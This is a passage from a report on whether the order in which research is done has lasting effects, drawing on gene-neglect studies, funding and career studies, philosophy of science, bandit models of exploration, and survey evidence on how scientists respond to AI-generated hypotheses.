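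In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts later let the download counts build up and then reversed them in some worlds, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false ranking became partly true, because visitors tried the songs that seemed popular. The best songs recovered over time, but people in the reversed worlds downloaded less music overall.

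A visitor can judge a song in minutes and download several, while a laboratory may need two years to find out whether a project was worth doing. Good projects at the bottom of a ranking may therefore take much longer to recover than good songs did, if anyone tries them at all.

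## How often early choices have lasted in science

Experiments can contradict a scientific theory's predictions, whereas a keyboard layout can stay popular for a century without facing such a test. Suppose a false theory takes an early lead, and each later test independently has a 30% chance of exposing the error. The chance that the theory survives ten tests is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If science generally works like this, a bad start only delays the discovery of the truth, and the argument for neutrality is stronger for scientific theories than for technologies.

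But testing removes only the false claims that somebody tests. If nobody studies a gene, no failed prediction will reveal its importance. Early choices could therefore have lasting effects on what scientists study even if they have none on what scientists believe about it. Lasting effects on what scientists study are also much easier to measure than effects on belief, because anyone can count papers and grants. To show that an inferior theory has survived, we need a better theory to compare it with, and perhaps nobody has developed one.

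### Why a few genes get most of the attention

Researchers looking for the genetic causes of a disease have over 19,000 genes to choose from. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues find it puzzling that so many of these genes remain underexplored more than two decades after the Human Genome Project mapped them. Aled Edwards and colleagues had complained about the same thing in *Too many roads not taken* (2011). They found that more than 75% of research on human proteins still went to the 10% that scientists had known about before the genome was mapped. They thought scientists neglected the rest because they lacked research tools, such as chemicals that act on only one protein.

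Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, measured how long this pattern has lasted. The genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. On average, an early gene received about five times as much work as a later one. The ranking of genes by number of publications also changed little. The rank correlation between the years up to 2010 and the years 2011 to 2015 was 0.84, where 1 means an identical order.

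Genes discovered early might get more attention because they are easier to study, in which case the order of discovery had no effect of its own. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, which found that over a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature, considers whether social habits or unusual biology explain the neglect. Stoeger and colleagues' data suggest that both matter. They gave a statistical model 430 physical, chemical and biological features of each gene, such as its length and how much protein cells make from it. The model's predicted ranking of genes by number of publications correlated with the real ranking at 0.64. Similar features predicted, less accurately, when scientists first reported on a gene. Genes discovered early therefore get more attention partly because some of them were easier to find decades ago and are still easier to study.

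Adding the year of the first report raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.75, so the date carries some information that the features do not. This doesn't prove that an early report causes later attention, because the date might reflect an advantage that nobody measured. Genes from the same family can be compared more closely because they are chemically similar. The first member of a family, such as AKT1, tends to have more publications than the second, such as AKT2.

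Genes that were studied early get more attention than their importance alone explains. The most-studied genes are three to five times more likely to show certain genetic signs of importance, such as links to human traits, but they receive 13 times as much attention as the least-studied ones. The gene C1orf106 had the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, yet until recently nobody had followed it up.

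Some of these gaps will probably close, but slowly. Stoeger and colleagues found that 27% of genes had never had a full publication, although data that could guide experiments already existed for 83% of these. Extrapolating from recent trends, they estimated that scientists would need at least another five decades to study every gene sufficiently. So even if premise 1 is true in the long run, it can be badly wrong at year twenty. Good evidence can sometimes overcome a late start, though. Publications on six genes rose sharply after scientists recognised the genes' medical importance.

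Researchers have often kept studying familiar genes even after experiments pointed to new ones. Genome-wide experiments measure thousands of genes at once, so their results depend less on which genes are already popular. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* reports that these experiments frequently identify little-studied genes, but researchers drop many of them when they write up the results. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* describes the same problem early in the pandemic, when researchers largely ignored genes that genome-wide data had linked to the disease unless those genes were already well studied. Follow-up work on the neglected genes may have come later.

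Drug development shows a similar pattern. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle* (2023) models how developers choose which proteins their drugs should act on. The model matches the real spread of drugs across proteins only if proteins that have already been targeted attract new trials. In simulations with this preference, developers aimed 175 drugs, or 17% of the total, at a single protein and tried 1,121 proteins altogether. When they instead searched the network of interacting proteins, they tried 4,055 and never aimed more than 10 drugs at any of them. But a new target may not lead to a new treatment, and developers may reasonably prefer a protein that has already proved safe to interfere with, so the number of proteins left untried in the simulation doesn't show how many useful drugs have been missed.

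### Chemists' choice of experiments

Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015), in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, compared scientists' actual choices with thousands of alternatives. They represented biomedical chemistry as a network that links two molecules if they appear in the same paper or patent. According to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*, their data covered more than 2 million papers, almost 300,000 patents and over 30,000 molecules. An experiment that links two distant molecules counts as riskier than one that links close neighbours.

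Scientists mostly worked on well-known molecules and their neighbours, and they became more cautious over time. Caution suits a new field, where even a safe experiment has a good chance of finding something, but in a mature field it mainly produces repeats. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), experiments in the most efficient strategies grew riskier and moved further from well-known molecules as the field aged. In a companion study, scientists were six times more likely to repeat a known link than to report a new one.

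It is less clear that these habits change what chemists eventually find. Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* that Rzhetsky and colleagues defined a strategy's efficiency by how many experiments it needs to find a given share of the links that scientists now know about. The comparison therefore measures how much work each strategy takes to reach the same known network. This is a good way to study acceleration, but it leaves out links that a different history would have found and ours has not. Ball adds that finding out how a known drug works can be very useful without creating a link.

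The choice of strategy could still greatly affect which links are known at a given date. If two strategies have each found half of the network by year twenty, the cautious one may have revealed a great deal about a few molecules and the riskier one a little about many. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports a related finding, that scientists combined facts into new discoveries faster when the papers behind those facts were close together in the citation network. Its authors interpret this as path dependence. But closely connected facts may also be more relevant to each other, so some of this pattern would probably appear whatever the order of research.

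### Star scientists, early grants and the cost of changing topic

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 narrow fields that had lost one of these scientists with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

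After a star scientist died, papers by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. Five years later, the rise made up for the fall. The rise was greatest for influential work, reaching 38% for papers in the most-cited 1%. Most of the new authors came from outside the field. They worked on its mainstream questions, but drew on newer ideas and were less likely to build on the star's work.

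A star's death is unlikely to result from the state of the field, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations for genes. The stars' presence alone had apparently kept outsiders away, since only three of the 452 had sat on a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant review panel in their last five years, and only three had edited journals. Outsiders seemed to enter less often when the star's collaborators held such positions, although not all of these differences were statistically significant.

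If an early choice of projects helps someone become the leading figure in a field, it could influence the field's direction for decades. But that influence weakened after the star died, which is unlike the absorbing barriers in Arthur's model. The newcomers did not necessarily overturn the field's beliefs. They also did not publish more in total, so their papers in the field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The deaths changed which topics people studied and how they approached them, but did not clearly increase the amount of research.

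Early funding can also have lasting effects on careers. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied a Dutch programme for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates. Reviewers scored every application, and the programme funded those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had almost the same scores, so the grant was the main difference between them. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, a gap of about €180,000. Bol and colleagues found no evidence that the winners did better because of what they achieved with the first grant. Having won seemed to be an advantage in itself, and part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often.

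This resembles the effect of a ranking that a funder follows, where moving an applicant across the cut-off can matter a great deal even when the applications on either side are equally good. The study followed money and people, though, so we can't infer that the losers' topics went unstudied. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, found by contrast that young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant were more likely to leave the NIH system, but those who stayed later produced work with more impact than the narrow winners did.

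In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for work on specified topics. He found that persuading a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money, but he estimated that the extra cost might be worth paying because these grants attracted more productive scientists. So, as with fuel taxes and car patents, past work makes a change of direction expensive but possible. Funders also have to want the change, and a study by Lixia Yao and colleagues, described in Nautilus, found that previous allocations influence US biomedical resources far more than current health needs do.

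### Whether successful science could have turned out differently

The studies above concern what scientists work on. It is much harder to show that an early choice has left them with the wrong theory, or with one of several good ones. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?* (2000), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of a subject would have to reach equivalent results. *Inevitabilists* answer yes, and *contingentists* answer no.

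Inevitabilists start from the fact that everyone investigates the same world. If a theory makes accurate predictions across many kinds of experiment, it probably describes something real, and a rival group that did equally well would have to describe the same thing. The group might use other words or equations, but someone could translate its results into ours. Contingentists reply that the evidence may leave room for more than one successful theory. Which one people develop then depends on history, and a theory that gets decades of work will look better than one that gets none.

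Hacking's distinction between questions and answers shows that the two views are less opposed than they seem. Someone can believe that a question has only one right answer and still accept that people might never have asked it. An inevitabilist of this kind should expect the order of research to matter wherever one project leads researchers to ask the next question.

The best-known candidate for a successful alternative comes from quantum mechanics. On the standard view that physicists adopted in the 1920s, a particle generally has no definite position until someone measures it. In 1927 Louis de Broglie presented a theory in which every particle always has a position and a wave guides its movement. He gave it up after colleagues criticised it. David Bohm developed the same idea independently in 1952 and showed that it made the same predictions as the standard theory for ordinary experiments.

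James Cushing, a physicist and philosopher, argued in *Quantum Mechanics* (1994) that Bohm's version of quantum mechanics could have become standard if events in the 1920s had gone a little differently. By the time Bohm published it in 1952, a generation of physicists had trained in a theory that worked, and they saw little reason to change. Experiments could not correct the choice because the two theories predicted the same results.

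Inevitabilists can make two good replies. First, standard quantum mechanics and Bohm's theory use the same central equation and would have led engineers to the same transistors and lasers, so the disagreement is over how to interpret a shared result. Second, physicists had reasons to prefer the standard theory. Bohm's requires distant particles to influence each other instantly, which makes it hard to combine with relativity. Cushing's case is strong evidence that two different accounts of the world can fit the same data, but weaker evidence that physicists chose between them only because of historical circumstances. If the end state is described only by its predictions and devices, the choice may have made little difference.

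Gregory Radick, a historian of science, makes a similar argument about genetics in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023). Gregor Mendel had crossed varieties of pea and sorted the offspring into clear types, such as yellow or green. The Oxford zoologist Raphael Weldon pointed out that real peas come in many intermediate shades. He wanted a theory in which the effect of an inherited factor depends on the other factors present and on the environment. Weldon died in 1906, aged 46, with his book on inheritance unfinished, and his opponents made Mendel's simple cases the starting point of the subject. Radick thinks biology might have developed differently if Weldon had lived to finish the book.

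Radick and Annie Jamieson tested part of this idea by teaching an introductory genetics course they had designed around Weldon's approach, with less emphasis on Mendel's peas and more on how genes act in different circumstances. Students who took it became less inclined to believe that genes determine what people are like, while students on a conventional course did not change on average. Jamieson and Radick call the study exploratory. It suggests that the order in which students meet ideas can affect what they believe, but it does not show that the order changes what biologists discover.

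The history of Mendel's work also gives inevitabilists some support. Scientists neglected it for over three decades, until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently reported similar results in 1900. Modern geneticists know that genes interact with one another and with the environment, so they reached much of Weldon's view without his book. Radick's argument is more convincing about which ideas textbooks present first than about which facts biologists would have found.

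*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) makes the most sweeping argument for contingency. It compares science to a computer program that looks for the lowest point of a landscape by always stepping downhill. The program stops in the first valley it reaches, even if there is a deeper one elsewhere. Height represents the combined shortcomings of a scientific framework, including what it fails to explain, how hard it is to calculate with, and how much it obscures. Mabrok argues that scientists are almost certainly in one of the shallower valleys, because their training, mathematics and institutions all favor small improvements on existing work.

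Mabrok argues by analogy, using examples chosen to illustrate the argument. Nobody has measured how much a framework holds research back, let alone compared ours with the best possible one. The examples also vary in strength. One of the better ones is significance testing, which researchers adopted partly because it was practical before computers. Many journals still expect it, although computers have made the main alternatives practical too.

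Another example is the theory of lift on an aircraft wing. The version engineers have taught for a century works best for wings with a single sharp trailing edge. In 2022 Haithem Taha and a colleague published a more general theory, based on a principle of mechanics that the pioneers of flight could have used. This may show how long an available approach can be neglected. But the old theory turned out to be a special case of the new one, and Taha did eventually find the new one, so an inevitabilist could call this history a long delay.

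Mabrok is more persuasive in replying to the objection that experiments correct bad theories. Experiments limit what a theory can predict, but theories with the same predictions can differ in how easily people extend them. Newton's mechanics and Joseph-Louis Lagrange's later reformulation of it predict the same motion for a falling stone, but Lagrange's version is much easier to extend to other parts of physics. Using a theory that is harder to extend could therefore affect which discoveries people make next, even though no experiment would show that it was wrong.

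False theories raise a different problem, because the tests that should remove them may not be independent. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that as scientists grow closer, they become more certain of their findings, but those findings become less likely to replicate. If all ten tests of a false theory share a flaw, they may be worth little more than one test, and the theory's chance of surviving is then closer to 70% than to 3%. But scientists do change their minds when the evidence is strong enough. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies have found little support for the claim that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices.

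### The hardware lottery

In one case from computing, researchers can identify what held back a better approach. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available machines and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the deep neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI. Researchers had the main ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the general-purpose processors of the time handled the necessary calculations badly, and most of the field preferred other approaches until the 2010s.

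Neural networks took off when researchers began to run them on graphics processors, which companies had developed largely for video games. Hooker notes that in 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, among other things, and that a year later another team did similar work with two ordinary processor cores and four graphics processors.

Neural networks did succeed in the end, but their recovery depended on an industry that was trying to improve video game graphics. Hooker points out that chip makers now design their products around neural networks. An approach that needs a different kind of chip may face the same difficulty that neural networks once did, and building a new chip costs far more than writing a new program. Any better ideas that never got suitable hardware would be missing from the record, so we can't infer from this case how often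 the best approach wins.

The neural network example also weakens premise 2 in a way that the genes do not. If an adviser in 1990 had ranked neural networks first, researchers would have tested them fairly but on unsuitable machines. They would have got a poor result and might reasonably have dropped the idea. The same project would have succeeded twenty-five years later.

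## What bandit models say about the first projects tried

Neural networks would have failed a test in 1990 because the machines were unsuitable. A good idea can also fail its first tests through bad luck, and researchers who then drop it stop collecting the evidence that would correct them. *Bandit models*, the standard mathematical way to study this problem, show when people return to an option they passed over (premise 1) and how the first results can decide which method people use later (premise 2).

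Bandit models are named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, each with its own fixed but unknown chance of paying out. The only way to learn about a machine is to play it. Playing the machine that looks best earns the most now (*exploitation*), while playing another may reveal something better (*exploration*). Doctors testing a new treatment face the same conflict, since they want to learn which treatment works but also to give each patient the better one. In research, a slot machine corresponds to a method or line of work that a laboratory can use repeatedly, not a project it does once.

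### The Gittins index

How much a laboratory should explore depends on how much future successes matter to it. Economists represent this with a *discount factor*, β, between 0 and 1. If β is 0.9, a success in the next period is worth 90% as much as a success now. This could be because the laboratory is impatient or because it has a 10% chance of losing its funding each period.

Suppose a laboratory has an established method that succeeds with a known chance s. A new method has a 30% chance of always working and a 70% chance of never working, and one trial will show which. If it works, the laboratory gets a success in every period from now on. If it doesn't, the laboratory loses one period and goes back to the old method. The two choices are equally good when

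s = 0.3 + 0.7βs, or s = 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7β)

This break-even value of s is the new method's *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins. It is 0.30 for a laboratory that cares only about the current period, 0.81 if β is 0.9, and 0.98 if β is 0.99. An option's index is the sure payoff per period that would make you indifferent between taking that payoff forever and trying the option, if you could switch to the sure payoff at any time. Weitzman's reservation price is the same idea for boxes that reveal their full value when opened. Gittins showed that always choosing the option with the highest index is the best strategy if the options are independent and an option changes only when someone uses it.

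Discounting limits exploration because any loss from a trial comes now and most of the benefit comes later. If β is 0.9 and the old method works 85% of the time, the laboratory should never try the new one, since its index is 0.81. This is a reasonable decision, but it leaves a 30% chance that a perfect method goes unused forever. If an AI system persuaded the laboratory to try the new method first, the chance that the laboratory would use it long term would rise from 0% to 30%. The laboratory would expect to lose less than 2% of the total value of its work.

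### How an optimal researcher can settle on the worse option

*Incomplete learning* means settling permanently on one option without learning whether another is better. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a shopkeeper who doesn't know which of two prices is more profitable and learns only from whether each customer buys. A shopkeeper who discounts the future and follows the best possible strategy eventually charges one price forever, and it may be the less profitable one. Two identical shops can end up with different prices because their first few customers behaved differently.

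Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram proved in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits* (1992) that if options are independent and each has a finite number of possible types, any option an optimal researcher picks, including the first project tried, has some chance of being the choice from then on. Brezzi and Lai showed in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000) that discounting leads to incomplete learning in a more general model.

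Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, found that under general conditions an optimal decision maker's beliefs settle, but not always on the truth. In some cases, though, the best strategy does lead to complete learning. These theorems show that people can stop learning before they reach the truth, but not how often this happens.

### An example with two methods

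Suppose method A succeeds 60% of the time and method B 80% of the time. A research team knows neither figure and begins by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). After s successes and f failures with a method, it estimates that method's success rate as (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2). The estimate is 1/2 for an untried method, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure. The team always uses the method with the higher estimate, and stays with its current method if the two are equal. Computer scientists call this rule *greedy* because the team never tries a method just to learn more about it.

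An AI system tells the team to start with A. B's estimate stays at 1/2 until someone tries it, so the team tries B only if A's estimate falls below 1/2, which happens only when A's failures outnumber its successes. Let h be the chance that A's failures ever outnumber its successes.

The first trial of A fails with probability 0.4, and then failures are ahead immediately. It succeeds with probability 0.6, and then failures must gain two places, first to draw level and then to go ahead. Each of these gains has probability h, so

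h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the correct one is 2/3. With no trials, the chance that failures get ahead is 0. If that chance is at most 2/3 within some number of trials, then allowing one more trial makes it at most 0.4 + 0.6 × (2/3)², which is again 2/3. The chance therefore never exceeds 2/3, however many trials are allowed, so h is 2/3 and the team has a 1 in 3 chance of never trying B.

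If the AI system tells the team to start with B instead, the chance h that the team ever leaves B satisfies h = 0.2 + 0.8h². The smaller solution is 1/4, so the team has a 3 in 4 chance of never leaving B. For any success rate p above one half, the chance of ever leaving the first method is (1 − p) ÷ p.

A team that never tries B sees no sign that anything is wrong. As it keeps working with A, its estimate for A approaches 0.6, above the 0.5 it still assumes for B, and it becomes more confident in A.

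A team may leave A, have bad luck with B and go back. But it can't alternate forever, because it would learn both success rates accurately and stop using the worse method. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) proves this for greedy choice between two unequal options. Across all possible sequences of switches, the team settles on B about 60% of the time if it starts with A and about 81% of the time if it starts with B. The adviser's steering power is therefore a little over 0.2.

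A team that followed the Gittins index would be less sensitive to the order. If β is 0.9, the index of an untried method with a uniform prior is about 0.70. A's index approaches 0.6 as evidence builds up, so the team is certain to try B eventually. But B has a one in five chance of failing its first trial, which would lower its index to about 0.50. If A then keeps succeeding about 60% of the time, B may never get a second trial.

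### How much it helps to try both methods first

If a funder requires the team to try each method ten times before choosing, the team has the same evidence whichever method came first. If one method has a higher estimate, the team picks it in either case, and everything that follows is the same. The order can matter only when the two methods have equal records, because the team then stays with the one it used last. Such ties happen 12% of the time, so the adviser's steering power is at most 0.12. With fifty trials of each method, it is less than 0.01.

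The team can still make a mistake unrelated to the order. A is ahead by luck in about 11% of cases after ten trials of each method, and in about 1% after fifty. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example in which a greedy learner tries each of two options once and still has a 1 in 4 chance of getting stuck on the worse one.

Forced trials work much less well when the methods are nearly equal. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when two options are close, the chance that greedy learners never choose the better one after the forced trials is at least proportional to one divided by the square root of the number of those trials. Making this chance ten times smaller could therefore take a hundred times as many trials. The worse of two similar methods performs almost as well, but it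 may still lead to a different end state.

How long a test takes also matters. Ten tests of each of two methods may take a week if the tests are computer simulations. If each test takes two years, a laboratory that runs one at a time would need forty years.

### Communities that share their results

Suppose ten laboratories each start with A, follow the greedy rule and never share results. The chance that none of them ever tries B is (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. If they take turns and share every result, they behave like a single team, and the chance is 1 in 3. But about a third of the isolated laboratories never try B themselves, so they would do better to work separately for a while and then compare results.

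The philosopher Kevin Zollman calls this kind of temporary disagreement *transient diversity*. In 2007 he published simulations of it, using a model from economics. We can picture the model as doctors choosing between two drugs. They all know that the old drug works 50% of the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, sees some colleagues' results and updates their beliefs about the new drug. If a run of bad luck persuades all the doctors to use the old drug, they stop learning about the new one and never return to it.

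Zollman compared groups in which every doctor saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the worse drug. In the ring, misleading results reached only a few doctors at a time, so others kept testing the new drug.

Zollman's main historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach samples from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, and most researchers gave up the idea for more than twenty years. But Palmer had used a stain that hardly shows the bacterium responsible. Robin Warren saw it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for their work on it. A comparison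 of end states in 1974 would have shown that Palmer's study greatly affected how doctors treated ulcers. By 2005 most of that effect had gone, though many patients had suffered in the meantime.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the ring's advantage is fragile. With ten doctors, it fell below 2 percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected groups chose the better drug 99.12% of the time and the rings 100%. But the fully connected groups took an average of 20 rounds to agree, and the rings 1,977.

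The ring helped most when there were few researchers, small samples and very similar options. Some new fields probably look like this, but nobody knows how many. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They prefer having some researchers keep testing unpromising theories, or requiring stronger evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory. Either approach keeps the benefit of diversity, which appeared in all the models they discuss, without hiding results from anyone.

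Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now accepts that diversity matters mainly for hard problems. He also cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's work. But laboratories left to themselves may explore too little, because exploration is a *public good*. A laboratory that tests an unpromising method uses its own resources, while everyone benefits from the result.

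### Why good forecasts are not enough

Suppose an AI system forecasts a success rate of 60% for method A and 50% for method B. Every laboratory trusts these forecasts, sees all earlier results, updates on them correctly and uses the method that looks better. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the chance of nobody ever trying B is at least the gap between the two forecasts, here 10%. The theorem assumes that the forecasts correctly reflect what anyone could know at the start, so bad advice is not the cause.

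If laboratories update correctly, new results don't change the gap on average, so its average across all possible histories stays at 10 percentage points. When a laboratory first switches to B, the gap is zero or negative. The positive average must therefore come entirely from histories where nobody switches. Since the gap can't exceed 100 points, those histories must make up at least 10% of the total.

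Even a small share of laboratories that give uncertain methods the benefit of the doubt can make a large difference, because the others learn from their results. The more optimistic these few are, the smaller the chance that the community misses the better method. Pessimism about uncertain methods does not reduce that chance.

A laboratory that makes several choices in a row has more reason to explore, because it can use what it learns. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) modeled this situation in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. Each person makes a fixed number of choices, incurs a small penalty for each trial and then gives all the results to the next person. The community still has some chance of giving up on the better option for good, however many choices each person gets. They conclude that someone outside the group has to encourage exploration.

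Greedy choice can work well when there are many options. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) studies cases where the number of options is at least the square root of the number of trials, such as 100 options for 10,000 trials. In these cases, a greedy learner explores as a side effect, because it drops disappointing options and moves on until it finds a good one. This suggests that the result will be good, but if several options are good, the order in which the learner tries them can determine which one it keeps.

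### Advice that improves exploration

An adviser can also use its influence to get neglected methods tested. Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry showed this in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014) by modelling an adviser who sees everyone's results and makes recommendations to people who each choose only once and care only about their own result.

For example, suppose method A is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7 to every laboratory, and method B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 4, so the first laboratory picks A, and everyone sees the result. If A is worth 3, the second laboratory tries B. If A is worth 7, nobody ever tries B, even though there is an even chance that it is worth 8.

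Now suppose that only the adviser sees the results. It recommends B to the second laboratory whenever A was worth 3, and one time in three when A was worth 7. A laboratory that receives this recommendation can't tell whether A was worth 3 or 7. A was worth 3 in three quarters of such cases and 7 in the rest, so its average value is 4. Since B is also worth 4 on average, the laboratory has no reason to refuse.

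The adviser recommends B to the third laboratory if the second did not try it, or if the second found that it was worth 8. The third laboratory again can't tell these cases apart, but when the adviser recommends B, B is worth 6 on average and A only 5.5, so the laboratory follows the advice. By then the second or third laboratory is certain to have tried B, and every later laboratory can use the better method.

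This adviser's steering raises the chance that anyone tries B from 50% to 100%, and no laboratory from the fourth onwards is worse off as a result. Steering can therefore help a research community. Many of the systems described earlier in this report instead rank the most promising option first, which encourages greedy choice.

The scheme works by keeping results from the people who need them, which is an obvious drawback in science. Laboratories that could read the first result would refuse to try B whenever A was worth 7. Banihashem and colleagues mention an alternative from later research, in which everyone sees all the results and the adviser pays some people to explore. A grant reserved for little-tested methods does much the same thing. An AI system could also say openly that it ranked a project highly because of what others would learn from it, though laboratories would then need some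 other reason to take on a project that looked less promising for them.

### Where bandit models do not fit research

The standard model assumes that an option stays the same while nobody uses it. But research methods often improve because of work elsewhere, as neural networks did when graphics processors became available. In the standard model, a team that had abandoned neural networks would have had no reason to return to them. Mathematicians call problems where unused options change *restless bandits*, and the Gittins index does not always give the best strategy for them. Real researchers may therefore be more likely to reconsider an old idea than the model suggests, if they notice what has changed.

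The list of options also changes as new methods appear. A new method may be promising enough to draw a team away from A, even if B was not. If it resembles B, the team may discover B's strengths by using it. But the team may also try new methods instead of returning to B, because an untested method may look more attractive than one that failed its only trial.

Results with one method often carry information about others, although A and B are unrelated in the example. After the first Rho kinase blocker did well in the search for an eye treatment, a second was an obvious candidate. When options are this closely related, it may matter little which is tried first, because either can show how good the whole group is. But one unlucky failure can also discredit the whole group. People may still explore too little, because the theorem about forecasts holds even when results with A are informative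 about B.

The models that Banihashem and colleagues study also assume that everyone sees every result and wants the same thing. In practice, many failures go unpublished, so other laboratories may think a method is better than it is. Laboratories also differ in their equipment and aims. Banihashem and colleagues cite several studies in which greedy choice works well because people's circumstances vary enough, although these studies make strong assumptions about how circumstances affect results. A laboratory whose equipment suits B will try B, and the others can learn from the result. This is probably the best reason to expect real research communities to explore more than the team in the example, as long as laboratories continue to choose according to their own circumstances.

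## How far researchers follow AI suggestions

An AI system's ranking has no effect if nobody follows it, even when the order of research matters a great deal. In the example with two drugs, the order changed the chance that doctors mainly use drug A by 20 percentage points. Suppose the staff test A first 70% of the time when the AI system recommends A, and 50% of the time when it recommends B. The recommendation then changes the chance that doctors mainly use A by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points.

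*Uptake* is the share of choices that advice changes, compared with what people would have chosen without it. It is usually lower than the share of advice that people accept, because they would have done some of it anyway. The researchers who worked with Robin tested the five drugs it ranked highest, so they accepted its advice in full. To measure uptake, we would need to know which five they would have picked from the same list of 30 on their own.

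### Adopting a suggestion, changing a project and changing the order

Suppose an AI system suggests that the laboratory with ten projects add a control group to its third project. If the staff agree, they have adopted a suggestion, but they still do the same ten projects in the same order. If they instead accept a suggestion to test a different drug in that project, they have changed what is on the list. They change the order only if they move a project up or down the list, for example by starting with the seventh.

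Counting the suggestions a laboratory accepts can give a misleading picture of how much AI influences its research. One laboratory could accept ninety suggestions about statistics and wording without changing what it does first. Another might accept only the advice to start with project seven, which could affect its next twenty years much more.

Suggestions about content can still affect timing. If the control group adds six months to the third project, the seven projects after it start six months later. A new project at the top of the list delays all ten by two years, and the last one may never happen if the money runs out.

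### Hypotheses drawn from scientists' own papers

In May 2025, MIT disowned a paper that had seemed to show how scientists respond to AI suggestions, so it is no longer usable as evidence. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, found that materials scientists at a company came up with new ideas much faster with AI, Quanta Magazine reported.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of working scientists. The researchers took 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before a journal publishes them) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used an AI model to extract the puzzle each one addressed. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses about these puzzles without seeing the authors' own. Each author who took part received five AI hypotheses about their own paper and rated each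 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue it. Usable ratings came from 5,259 scientists.

The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Likelihood mattered most, and a difference in its rating was associated with about two and a half times as large a difference in willingness as an equal difference in the novelty rating.

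These preferences make acceptance an unreliable measure of uptake. Scientists liked the suggestions closest to what they were already thinking, which they were also most likely to pursue without AI. A laboratory that accepts only familiar suggestions may have a high acceptance rate but almost no uptake. Familiar suggestions might still have some effect, for instance by persuading a scientist to do a safe project now instead of a risky one.

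Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated them no less novel, feasible or likely to be true. Bao and colleagues found the same reluctance among scientists with more publications and those with longer careers, but the statistical evidence for both was weaker. Senior scientists may distrust AI or already have enough projects of their own. The study can't separate these explanations, because everyone knew that the hypotheses came from AI and nobody rated similar ones from a human colleague. Willingness was about 8% higher in medicine than in social science, where the reluctance came mainly from senior scientists.

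The obvious weakness of the study is that a scientist could say they would pursue a hypothesis, and rate it highly, without ever starting on it. The study also had only one participant for every 18 preprints, so people interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, though Bao and colleagues found no systematic differences in observable characteristics between those who replied and those who did not.

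### How much researchers change their minds without advice

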